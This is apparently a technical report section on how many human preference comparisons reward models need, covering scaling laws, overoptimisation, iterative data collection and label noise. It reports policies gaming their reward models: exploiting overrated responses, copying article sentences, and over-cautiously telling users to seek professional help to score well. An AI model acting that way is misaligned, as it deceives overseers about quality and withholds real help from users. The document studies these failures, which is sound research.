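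Another experiment shows that the point at which more data stops helping depends on the judge. The team had the 72-billion-parameter reward model pick the best of 256 responses to each prompt and scored its choices on two benchmarks that use an LLM judge. On AlpacaEval, where scores rise with length, results peaked after 600,000 training pairs. On Arena Hard, where the judge is told to value concise answers, they kept improving until about 10 million pairs, roughly 17 times as many.

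Developers can increasingly check mathematics and code with programs, so they most need reward models for subjective quality. Yet 15 million votes produced no visible trend in that area. Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that progress there depends less on the volume of pre-training data than on better ways of labelling and modelling preferences.

Training on the votes first still helped. The team trained reward models on three later datasets, once starting from an ordinary language model and once from a model already trained on the votes. The table gives the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three tests, adjusted for style.

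| Later dataset | Pairs | Arena votes: without → with forum votes | Mathematics: without → with | Code: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 64.8 → 66.7 | 69.9 → 77.2 | 60.8 → 69.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 67.3 → 70.2 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 68.1 → 68.9 | 79.4 → 83.0 | 72.2 → 73.5 |

Training on votes first helped most when the later dataset was small. On code, it added 8.6 points when the later dataset had 7,000 pairs, but only 1.3 points when it had 800,000. Models trained on forum votes and then 7,000 pairs beat models trained on 100,000 pairs without the votes on all three tests. Much of the benefit had appeared by 5 million votes. The later datasets differ in quality as well as size, so these results don't establish how many labels a given number of votes can replace. Some other scores fell slightly, and the largest model showed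 no consistent gain on safety. Still, a team that can afford only a few thousand careful comparisons has good reason to start from a model already trained on votes.

Near the end of training, at about 12.6 million pairs, the largest model's training loss dropped suddenly, which the team calls a "moment of epiphany". Extrapolating a smooth curve from the first 12 million pairs would have missed this drop. The team saw it in only one training run, so it may not recur.

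### A statistical baseline

Statistical theory gives a baseline for how quickly a reward model could learn under ideal conditions. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, consider a score that is a weighted sum of d features of the prompt and response. The features might include length or the number of factual errors. Training only has to find the weights. With n comparisons, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

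error ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

The error is the root-mean-square error in the predicted difference between two scores, over the training comparisons. C is a constant. When d is large, the error is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so each doubling of the comparisons cuts it by about 29%, and halving it takes four times as many. A reward with twice as many features needs twice as many comparisons to reach the same error. A similar bound holds when a team splits rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, but n then counts the rankings, not the pairs.

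The result assumes that the features are known in advance and stay fixed during training, that the true reward is exactly linear in them, and that labellers choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The scores must also stay within limits, because the full bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with their range. The factor is about 5 if scores run from −1 to 1, and about 150 if they run from −5 to 5. When the gap between two responses is wide, nearly every labeller picks the same one, so the labels can't be used to tell a gap of 5 points from one of 8.

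A developer can't apply this formula directly to a large network, mainly because it isn't clear what d should be. A 7-billion-parameter model might have a final layer that combines 4,096 features. If d is the number of those features, √(d/n) is about 0.25 with 64,000 comparisons. If d counts all 7 billion parameters, it is about 330, which would suggest that the model can't learn anything useful. The first estimate is too optimistic because training usually changes the features as well as the weights, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao point out for InstructGPT. The second is far too pessimistic because the language model has already learned most of what it needs before it is trained on any comparisons. The constant C is also unspecified, and an error in a score difference reduces accuracy only if it makes the model score the wrong response higher.

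The bound's shape is still a reason to be careful about extrapolating. If the shortfall in accuracy shrank by 29% with each doubling, each gain would also be 29% smaller than the last. Three successive doublings might add 1.5, 1.1 and 0.75 points. That averages 1.1, the same as OpenAI's figure between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Over so short a range, this curve would be hard to distinguish from a steady log-linear trend. But the next doubling would add only about half a point, so the $64,000 spent on it would buy about half the gain that the log-linear trend predicts.

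The bound also applies only to the kinds of comparison in the training data. If the two responses in every pair had the same length, the data could not be used to estimate how length affects the score, however many pairs there were. A policy trained to maximize the score can exploit such gaps. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao construct a case with four possible responses in which always choosing the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 of expected reward, whatever the number of comparisons. When they lower the scores of responses that the data cover poorly, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

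## How much better can a policy get for a given number of comparisons?

A reward model can do well on held-out comparisons and still produce a bad policy. Held-out pairs consist mostly of ordinary responses, but optimisation favours the responses that score highest, including any that the reward model badly overrates. Suppose it badly overrates one response in 1,000. Such responses appear in about 0.2% of pairs, so the flaw lowers pairwise accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But a sample of 1,000 responses has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and best-of-1,000 selection will then choose an overrated response.

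Gao and colleagues give an example in which a small reward model picks the best answer to a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Their gold reward model supplies the true scores. From 10 candidates, the small model picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. From 100, it picked a sentence about a swirling tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Gold scores vary like this on any one question, and a clear trend appears only in averages over many questions.

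*Llama 2* (2023) states that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model should translate directly into a better policy. However, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that when policies were trained against several reward models, accuracy alone did not reliably predict improvement. The best predictor of true improvement combined accuracy with the spread of scores across the policy's own responses, because a policy has little to learn from if its responses all score about the same. Reward models that were accurate on other systems' responses but not on the policy's own worked poorly for training, and policies tended to exploit their errors.

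### Gao's measurements in 2022

In the simulation by Gao and colleagues, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold reward model, standing in for human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better, so the labels contained no noise. The smaller reward models had 3 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.

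As the team optimised policies harder against the smaller models, the gold score rose and then fell along a predictable curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score was

best-of-N: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α mainly describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly overoptimisation sets in. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimisation makes the responses worse. Training on more comparisons raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimisation. The team found smooth formulas for how α and β change with the size of the reward model, but not for how they change with the amount of data.

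Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Larger models improved faster above this threshold but needed nearly as many comparisons to reach it. The researchers note that this last result contradicted some of their other internal findings and may be peculiar to their set-up.

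The model did poorly on small datasets because they contained too little information, not because they gave it too few training steps. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons take as many steps as one pass over 8,000, but they lowered the loss far less. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. The extra passes over the 2,000 comparisons didn't change the gold score at all.

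### A law for the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues supplied the missing formula in September 2026. They found that the best achievable gain in true reward grows as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL budget in nats, and the logarithm is natural. Whichever of log M and K is smaller limits the gain. A team with plenty of data but a cautious KL budget gains nothing from more labels, and a team with little data gains nothing from pushing the policy further.

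The proof uses a simplified world. There is a large pool of possible responses, and the true quality of each is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. Labellers compare M pairs, which the developers choose without knowing the responses' quality or which prompt will come up later. The starting policy picks among relevant responses without regard to quality, so on average it gets average quality. The theorem puts a ceiling on how far any policy can improve on that:

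gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

A limit on KL divergence from the starting policy also limits how much a policy can improve, because very good responses are rare and producing them reliably requires a large divergence. If response quality follows a bell curve, about one of the starting policy's responses in 740 is more than three standard deviations above average. Putting all the probability on those responses gives a KL divergence of log 740, or 6.6 nats. The gain in quality grows roughly with the square root of the divergence.

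The exact argument takes four steps:

1. A standard inequality from information theory limits how much an average can change when a policy moves by K nats. For any quantity f, the average of f under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old policy.
2. Let f be t × (reward − average reward), where t is any positive number. The old policy ignores quality, so its rewards are ordinary draws from the bell curve, and the logarithm in step 1 is at most t²σ²/2.
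3. The average of f under the new policy is t × gain. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
4. This holds for every t, so the tightest version uses the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, t = √(2K)/σ. The result is gain ≤ σ√(2K).

**The limit from the data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so the best estimate of its quality is the average. A policy can therefore gain only by choosing compared responses that are relevant to the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. Even if their quality were known exactly, the policy could do no better than choose the best one.

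The rest of the proof bounds how good that best response can be:

1. Let Z be the amount by which the best relevant compared response exceeds the average, or zero if none does. Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × excess) over all those responses, since the largest term can't exceed the whole sum.
2. Each response contributes e^(t²σ²/2) on average, so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2).
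3. Taking logarithms gives t × gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2. (This uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.)
4. This is the inequality from the first half of the proof with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t gives gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Both limits hold at once, so the lower one applies.

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get near the ceiling if it is trained on comparisons of every pair among about √(2M) responses. With perfect labels, these comparisons reveal the full ranking of those responses, and the policy favours the highest-ranked relevant one as far as its KL budget allows. When both K and the amount of relevant data are large, the policy comes within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. The method also works with noisy labels because each response is compared many times, so the share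 of comparisons it wins is a good guide to its quality even when many individual labels are wrong.

The table shows how slowly the data term grows.

| Comparisons (M) | ln M | √(ln M) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8.0 | 2.83 | – |
| 30,000 | 10.3 | 3.21 | 0.38 |
| 300,000 | 12.6 | 3.55 | 0.34 |

The second tenfold increase improves the policy about 90% as much as the first but requires 270,000 new comparisons instead of 27,000, so each one contributes about an eleventh as much. Accuracy shows similar diminishing returns.

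### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues then tested the law with neural networks. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from Qwen3, a family of open language models. For each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena's public data, they generated 600 responses with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and split them into 300 pairs, giving 300,000 comparisons in total. They trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these, using each comparison once.

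They tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They ran best-of-N for many values of N, recorded the highest average gold score each reward model reached, and plotted these peaks against M. They then fitted four curves, each with two free parameters. The table gives R², the share of the variation a curve explains, for three of the settings.

| Reward model | Labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
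|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

Aouad and colleagues drew each noisy label at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which flipped 33.6% of the labels. The trend still held, but the fit was somewhat looser. They suspect that the errors need more comparisons to average out. The results also held when they replaced best-of-N with exponential tilting, which gives high-scoring responses more weight, in proportion to e^(b × score), where b sets the strength. Exponential tilting is an idealised version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

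The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it is much weaker evidence for √log M over log M. With exact labels, √log M fitted better by a statistically significant margin for the two larger reward models but not for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest model slightly better. The choice between these two curves matters little for planning. If both fit the range from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, increasing to 3 million would add 30% of the gain seen over that range under √log M, and 37% under log M.

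The results are harder to apply to real datasets because the team varied M by changing the number of prompts, with 300 pairs for each. 3,000 comparisons therefore covered 10 prompts, and 600 covered two. A real project with 3,000 comparisons may have close to 3,000 prompts. The curve shows the benefit of adding prompts with 300 comparisons each. A project that spreads its labels over more prompts might do better with a small dataset, and its curve might have a different slope.

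Results could also differ with human labellers, who disagree, tire and share biases, whereas the gold model scores every response by one consistent standard. If people reward confident errors, the true gain could level off sooner than the curve suggests. Assuming a bell curve seems less of a problem, because the team found that the gold scores for four prompts had lopsided distributions, yet the law still fitted.

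The experiment also didn't involve training a policy. Best-of-N and tilting both choose among responses that the original model has already written, while reinforcement learning can produce responses that the original would almost never write, and reward models are least reliable on those. The team also used the gold score to pick each peak, which a developer can't do. Aouad and colleagues propose testing human preferences and actual policy training next.

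### How far to push a policy

The theorem suggests that the KL budget K should increase by the same amount as log M, where M is the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes information in the labels, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. With ten times as many comparisons, K should rise by about 2.3 nats (ln 10). For best-of-N, KL is close to log N − 1 when N is large, so N can grow in proportion to M. A team that collects ten times as many comparisons can therefore use its reward model to choose from about ten times as many candidates.

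The formula doesn't directly give a setting, such as 12.6 nats for 300,000 comparisons, because the ceiling depends on p, and nobody knows p for a real dataset. Here p stands for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another. With 300,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 13.3 if p is 1 and 6.4 if p is one in a thousand.

The team's results suggest that real reward models get much less out of each comparison than the theorem allows. Their largest search, best-of-8,192, used about 8 nats. If p were 1 and the reward model used all the information in its labels, the amount of data would stop limiting the gains at about 1,500 comparisons, but the gains kept rising up to 300,000.

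The right budget also depends on the method, since reinforcement learning needs far more nats than best-of-N. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used reinforcement learning to optimise policies against a reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons. Performance collapsed only beyond about 200 nats, whereas log(1 + 2M) gives a budget of 7.6 nats even with p at 1. A developer who stopped at 7.6 nats would probably have missed most of the available improvement.

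In the theorem's proof, an ideal reward model scores each response at its expected quality given the labels, so a response unlike any in the data gets an average score. Optimising the policy too far then brings no benefit but does no harm, so the theorem doesn't predict a collapse. A neural network may give the same unfamiliar response a very high score, which makes excess optimisation dangerous.

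A KL penalty doesn't remove this danger. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. Bai and colleagues used such a small penalty that they thought it might be unnecessary. They recommend having people compare snapshots of the policy from different points in training. Since that is slow and expensive, they also split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and used one to train the policy and the other to score it. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's scores were lower. This divergence is a sign that the policy has begun to exploit the first model, but it can appear too late because two models trained on the same labellers' choices may share errors.

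### Does the 2,000-comparison threshold still hold?

Gao's threshold comes from GPT-3 models with at most 3 billion parameters, and more recent results suggest it is lower for modern models. When Aouad and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to their results for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, it explained 99% of the variation, even though about three of the ten points lay at or below 2,000 comparisons. The fit would have been much worse if the points had stayed flat and then risen suddenly. The smallest dataset is a poor test, however, because its 600 comparisons came from only two prompts and allowed a single training step.

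Wolf and colleagues trained a reward model of only 70 million parameters on 1,000 comparisons, and its signal was useful enough that policies trained against it improved before they collapsed. They started the reward model from a network that already had some training in following instructions, and trained it on the data five times over.

A likely explanation is that a reward model needs fewer labels when its starting model already represents the difference between a good answer and a bad one. Training then only has to find that difference and attach a score to it. A team that starts from an existing reward model may not face a threshold. However, none of these experiments repeats Gao's sweep of dataset sizes with current models and human labels, so the threshold of 2,000 comparisons is best treated as a result for older models. Passing that threshold was also not enough to produce a good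 policy. In Gao's experiments, 8,000 comparisons reduced the loss only from 0.693 to 0.655.

### Collecting comparisons in rounds

So far the comparisons have all come from one fixed policy. Many teams instead collect them in rounds, as Meta did for Llama 2, to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes. They train a policy, have labellers compare its new responses, retrain the reward model with the new labels, and train the policy again. Practitioners call data "on-policy" if the responses come from the current policy or a closely related one.

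*Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a reward model trained on responses from a mixture of other language models, including GPT-4 and Llama, rather than from the model it was meant to improve. On pairs of responses from that model, the reward model agreed with human assessors only 56% of the time. The mismatch may not explain all of the low agreement, since two responses from one model are often closer in quality, and so harder to tell apart, than responses from two different models.

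Bai and colleagues argue that the main problem is a shortage of good responses in the early data. If nearly all the comparisons are between mediocre answers, the reward model never learns to tell a good answer from an excellent one. Their harmlessness data were an extreme case because crowd workers had chosen the more harmful of two responses at each turn. The data therefore showed what to avoid but contained few skilful replies to dangerous requests. Policies trained on these data learned to score well simply by telling users to seek therapy or professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure.

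The best human evidence for collecting comparisons in rounds comes from a controlled experiment by the same team. They trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models. They trained a second using the same number, split equally between responses from early models, best-of-N responses, and responses from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. All other settings were identical, and crowd workers clearly preferred the second policy, so the improvement must have come from which responses the labellers compared. The experiment covered only helpfulness, with a single pair of training runs.

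Better responses are also harder to judge. Bai and colleagues' final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons from the early models, 70% on best-of-N responses and 67% on responses from the trained policies. A team that collects comparisons in rounds can therefore expect its reward model to be less accurate on new data even as its policy improves, which is another reason not to treat accuracy as the final measure.

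Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the labeller and 1,000 new comparisons in each round. Overoptimisation shrank each round, though some remained after the fourth. Part of the benefit came from having more data, and training on all 4,000 comparisons worked best. But even a reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 did much better than one trained on the first 1,000. In that case, as in the experiment by Bai and colleagues, the dataset was no larger and only the responses differed.

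In the simulation, restarting the policy from its original version each round was the most reliable approach, because a policy that had overoptimised once seldom recovered with more training. Discarding old data is risky. Meta found that a version of Llama 2 trained only on samples from the previous round became worse at writing rhyming poems. Bringing back the best samples from all earlier rounds fixed the problem.

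The largest reported savings come from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 9-billion-parameter policy and its reward model on choices simulated by a much larger reward model. One version collected all its comparisons on the starting policy's responses. Two others did better: one retrained the policy and its reward model after every 25,600 comparisons, and the other updated them after every 64. The most efficient version also chose which responses to compare. It generated 16 responses to each prompt and selected the pair on which 100 slightly different copies of its reward model's final layers disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched what the first version achieved with 200,000.

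In one of their examples, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. Comparing "positive" with "Neutral." shows which answer is preferred, while comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." adds little because both give the same answer. The tenfold reduction in comparisons comes from using fresh responses, choosing informative pairs, and making a small change to the training rule that stopped performance from collapsing. Earlier methods of this kind reduced the number of comparisons by a factor of two to five. Asghari and colleagues project that a million comparisons could achieve what would otherwise take a billion, but this extends fitted curves far beyond the data. The simulator that supplied the labels was also used to evaluate the results, so it's unclear how much of the reduction would remain with human labellers.

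These savings don't contradict the √log M law. Its proof assumes that developers choose all the pairs before seeing any labels, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work. When developers collect comparisons in rounds, the average response improves each time, so each new set of comparisons starts from a higher average.

Comparisons between the current policy's responses aren't necessarily informative. In simulations for *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), concentrating comparisons on the responses the starting policy was most likely to give worked poorly and improved little with more data. Choosing pairs for the information they would provide worked much better. *AERO* (2026) describes a method that samples 20 responses per prompt from the latest policy and pays for a label only when several reward models disagree. When they agree, the method uses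 their shared preference to train the policy but never the reward models, because that would train them on their own mistakes.

Rounds have also worked in a commercial product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a Meta model for chatting in character on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, each trained partly on conversations with its predecessors. In week-long trials with randomly assigned users, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement. This shows that a team can keep improving a policy over many rounds. But other parts of the training changed too, so we can't tell how much the fresh comparisons contributed. Engagement is also a different goal from answer quality.

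Despite how common the practice is, Lambert writes that the need for on-policy data is "not well documented", and the best number of rounds is even less certain. Gao and colleagues derived an estimate from their curve for reinforcement learning. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

β × d × log k

compared with a single round. Going from one round to four would then help as much as going from four to sixteen. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, and it must fail once the rounds become very short. Wolf and colleagues saw most of their gains within three rounds. For a team with a fixed number of comparisons to buy, the evidence favours spreading them over a few rounds, with enough in the first to train a usable reward model.

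## What do wrong labels cost, and which checks on human labellers help?

Extra data can make up for random mistakes in the labels, at a predictable cost, but not for mistakes that many labellers share.

### Slips, tastes and shared errors

Labellers sometimes misread a response or click the wrong button. They also have different tastes, so two of them can disagree without either being wrong. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from OpenAI's summarisation data. Two summaries of a post about a road trip received 11 votes each, while all 22 votes on two summaries of a post about dating a married man went to the same summary. A reward model should give the road-trip summaries nearly equal scores, and more votes on them would only confirm the tie.

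A single label doesn't show whether the labeller made a mistake or has unusual preferences, but discussion sometimes can. When Stiennon and colleagues labelled comparisons independently, they agreed on about 65% of the hardest and 80% of the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. Much of the disagreement probably came from details that one person had missed or criteria they hadn't settled, though some researchers may have given in to their colleagues.

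Errors that labellers share are harder to notice because they don't show up as disagreement. Ziegler and colleagues, in their 2019 summarisation work, told labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but didn't mention copying. Summaries that copy whole sentences from the article are usually accurate, and some labellers seem to have used copying as a quick test of accuracy, so the policy learned to copy. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones, but not to a baseline that repeated the article's first three sentences.

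More labels wouldn't have fixed this. Suppose two summaries are equally good, but 70% of labellers pick the one that copies. The measured share will typically be within 5 percentage points of 70% with 100 labels and within half a point with 10,000, so adding labels doesn't move it towards the correct share of 50%. A majority vote increases the error, since a majority of three such labellers picks the summary that copies 78% of the time.

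### What random errors cost

Suppose 60% of careful labellers would choose response A over response B. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the labels average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Now suppose each label has a probability p of flipping to its opposite. The average becomes

(1 − p) × 0.2 + p × (−0.2) = (1 − 2p) × 0.2

so flips at a rate of 10% shrink the signal from 0.2 to 0.16. The random scatter hardly changes, because each label is still +1 or −1, and the average of n such labels varies by about 1/√n from one sample to the next. To see the weaker signal equally clearly, a team has to reduce the scatter by the same factor of 1 − 2p. The number of labels must therefore grow by a factor of

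1 / (1 − 2p)²

| Labels flipped | Signal left | Labels needed | Equivalent doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 1.2 times | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times | 1.5 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 times | 2.6 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times | 4.6 |

A team that would need 64,000 comparisons with perfect labels needs 100,000 if 10% of the labels are flipped and 400,000 if 30% are. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of noise above 20% in many preference datasets, although such figures usually combine mistakes with differences of taste.

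The rule is accurate for close comparisons but underestimates the labels needed for clear ones. If 90% of careful labellers would choose A, a 10% flip rate multiplies the labels needed to measure the score gap by 2.6, rather than the 1.6 the rule gives, because the flips add noise to labels that would otherwise mostly agree.

Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels and found that reward models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy. In 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the models kept at least 90%. Flipping 30% of the labels is like keeping one comparison in every 6.25, but the models stay fairly accurate because accuracy grows slowly with data. The loss undoes fewer than three doublings of the data. If each doubling adds about one percentage point, a reward model that would have reached 70% falls to about 67%, or roughly 95% of its peak.

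Losses should be larger where the learning curve is steeper. On SafeRLHF, where each doubling of the data added 2.4 to 4.7 points, the formula predicts a loss of 6 to 12 points. But it doesn't explain the worst result, in which a 7-billion-parameter model kept only 79% of its accuracy on Anthropic's data. If that model's peak accuracy was around 70%, the flipped labels reduced it to 55%, barely better than guessing. The formula fails here possibly because a large network can memorise individual wrong labels, whereas the formula treats errors as noise that averages out.

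Shen and colleagues found that noise pushed the models' predicted probabilities towards 50% but seldom past it. For example, if 90% of careful labellers prefer A and 30% of labels flip, 66% of the recorded labels still favour A. Accuracy therefore hardly changes, but the score gap falls from 2.2 to 0.7. Smaller gaps give the policy a weaker incentive to improve, so the team may have to reduce its KL penalty to compensate. Aouad and colleagues' √log M law also still fitted after they flipped a third of the labels.

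### Label the same comparison again, or a new one?

A second and third label on a comparison can correct the first, but the same money could pay for labels on new comparisons. Which is the better buy depends on how often labellers are wrong. In OpenAI's 2020 training data, two labellers agreed 72% of the time. If their errors are independent, the calculation used earlier for InstructGPT's labellers gives each a probability a = 0.83 of being right. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

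a³ + 3a²(1 − a) = 0.92

The signal in a label is (2a − 1)², which is the noise formula turned upside down.

| | Chance of being right | Signal per comparison | Signal per label paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 83% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Majority of three | 92% | 0.72 | 0.24 |

Three labels on one comparison provide 1.6 times the signal of one label, while three labels on three new comparisons provide three times as much. Repeated labels make sense only if new comparisons are expensive to prepare. If preparing one costs c times as much as a label, a comparison with one label costs 1 + c and a comparison with three costs 3 + c. The two plans give equal value when

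0.44 / (1 + c) = 0.72 / (3 + c)

or when c is about 2.1. Single labels therefore win unless preparing a comparison costs more than about twice as much as labelling it. If a team already has prompts and generates both responses with a language model, preparation costs very little. It can cost more than the labels if a specialist has to write each prompt. The time a labeller spends reading doesn't count as preparation, since every new labeller has to read the comparison too.

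OpenAI's results help test the assumption that errors are independent. When Stiennon and colleagues replaced one label with the majority of three, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If the researchers were also right about 83% of the time, the formula predicts 78%. The team still collected only one label for most comparisons, to cover as many as possible.

**Repeated labels are worth collecting for test sets.** A reward model can average out errors across thousands of similar training comparisons, but a test should show whether the model was right on each one. With single labels that are 83% accurate, a perfect reward model would score 83%, and a true difference of 3 points between two models would appear as 2 points. With a majority vote of three labels, the perfect model would score 92% and the difference would appear as 2.5 points. Repeated labels also show how often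 labellers agree, which a team needs to know to estimate *a*. Tripling the labels on a test set of 1,000 comparisons takes only 2,000 extra labels, and the team can use the set for every model it trains.

### OpenAI's labelling programmes in 2019 and 2020

OpenAI changed almost everything about its labelling between two early projects. In the first, in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues hired labellers through the labelling company Scale AI and described the task with short instructions and about 100 examples. They collected many labels live during training to keep up with the changing policy. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model had often already been trained on some of that worker's labels.

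Afterwards, two of the researchers relabelled 100 questions for each of two tasks. Each question asked for the best of four responses, so random choices would agree 25% of the time.

| Who agreed with whom | Positive tone | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |

The paper's main text reports 38% and 46% agreement between researchers and labellers, but in the detailed results those figures are for pairs of labellers. On summaries, labellers agreed with one another more often than with the researchers, as one would expect if many used the same shortcut, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

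For the 2020 project, the researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements before writing instructions. New labellers took a paid training course, where for some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. During the main work, labellers wrote down what they thought each summary meant before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements by video call.

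During labelling, Stiennon and colleagues also drew between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool, so they could compare labellers and show them where they disagreed. To check whether labellers' standards gradually changed, they included comparisons between the same early model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. The share of labellers choosing the model's summaries stayed roughly constant, which suggests that their standards did too.

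Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on a subset of comparisons that both had labelled. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which is the same within the margin of error. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, which makes the two projects easier to compare. Between researchers and labellers, it was about 0.25 for tone and 0.17 for summaries in 2019, and 0.54 on the 2020 subset. The 2020 team made many changes at once, and the models being compared had also improved, so these figures can't show which change helped most.

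OpenAI found that removing weak labels from the training data generally made reward models less accurate. Labels that people were unsure about were less useful than confident ones, but including them worked better than leaving them out. Excluding the workers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

The noise formula suggests why. When every label has equal weight, adding a few from a weaker labeller helps if that person's 2a − 1 is more than half the average for the rest. If the others are right 83% of the time, the threshold is about 67%, so a labeller who is right 70% of the time is worth keeping, but one who clicks at random is not. For choosing between reward models, though, the team did filter. It used only test labels given with enough confidence that it expected 80% of them to match the researchers' choices.

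### Several annotators and outlier removal at NVIDIA

NVIDIA took nearly the opposite approach in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), having at least three people rate each response from 0 to 4 on qualities including helpfulness. If the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, the research team added two more people and kept the three closest ratings. Scale AI put each annotation through at least two human reviews and removed annotators whom it distrusted or who consistently disagreed with the others. Together, Scale AI and the research team discarded about half of all annotations.

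The team measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. For helpfulness, agreement rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines and removed outliers and unreliable annotators, then to 0.791 after it dropped the responses that annotators still disagreed on. For the preference labels on the same data, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that removing outliers alone raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.843.

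The method itself produces part of these gains. If five people each toss a coin, at least three must get the same result, so keeping the three closest answers would produce perfect agreement even from random answers. A high kappa after outlier removal shows that the remaining labels are consistent, but not that they are correct. Agreement before outlier removal is a better guide to the annotators' work, and independent labels on a fresh sample would be better still.

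HelpSteer2 produced good reward models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on it scored 88.8% on RewardBench, against 66.1% for the same model trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response. But HelpSteer2 also had more varied prompts and responses from stronger models, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the extra annotators.

Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from the OpenAI comparisons that had more than one label. One set contained the pairs with the highest agreement between labellers, one contained those with the lowest, one mixed levels of agreement in the same proportions as the original data, and one was a random sample. The mixed set produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set produced clearly the least accurate. Hard comparisons therefore seem worth including, but not on their own.

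Selecting comparisons by agreement also changed which qualities the reward model scored highly. Gooding and Mansoor compared its scores with expert ratings of news summaries. For the model trained on high-agreement pairs, the rank correlation was 0.75 for factual consistency and 0.35 for coherence. For the model trained on the mixture, it was 0.35 for consistency and 0.54 for coherence. A team that discards divisive comparisons may thus be deciding which qualities the policy will learn to produce.

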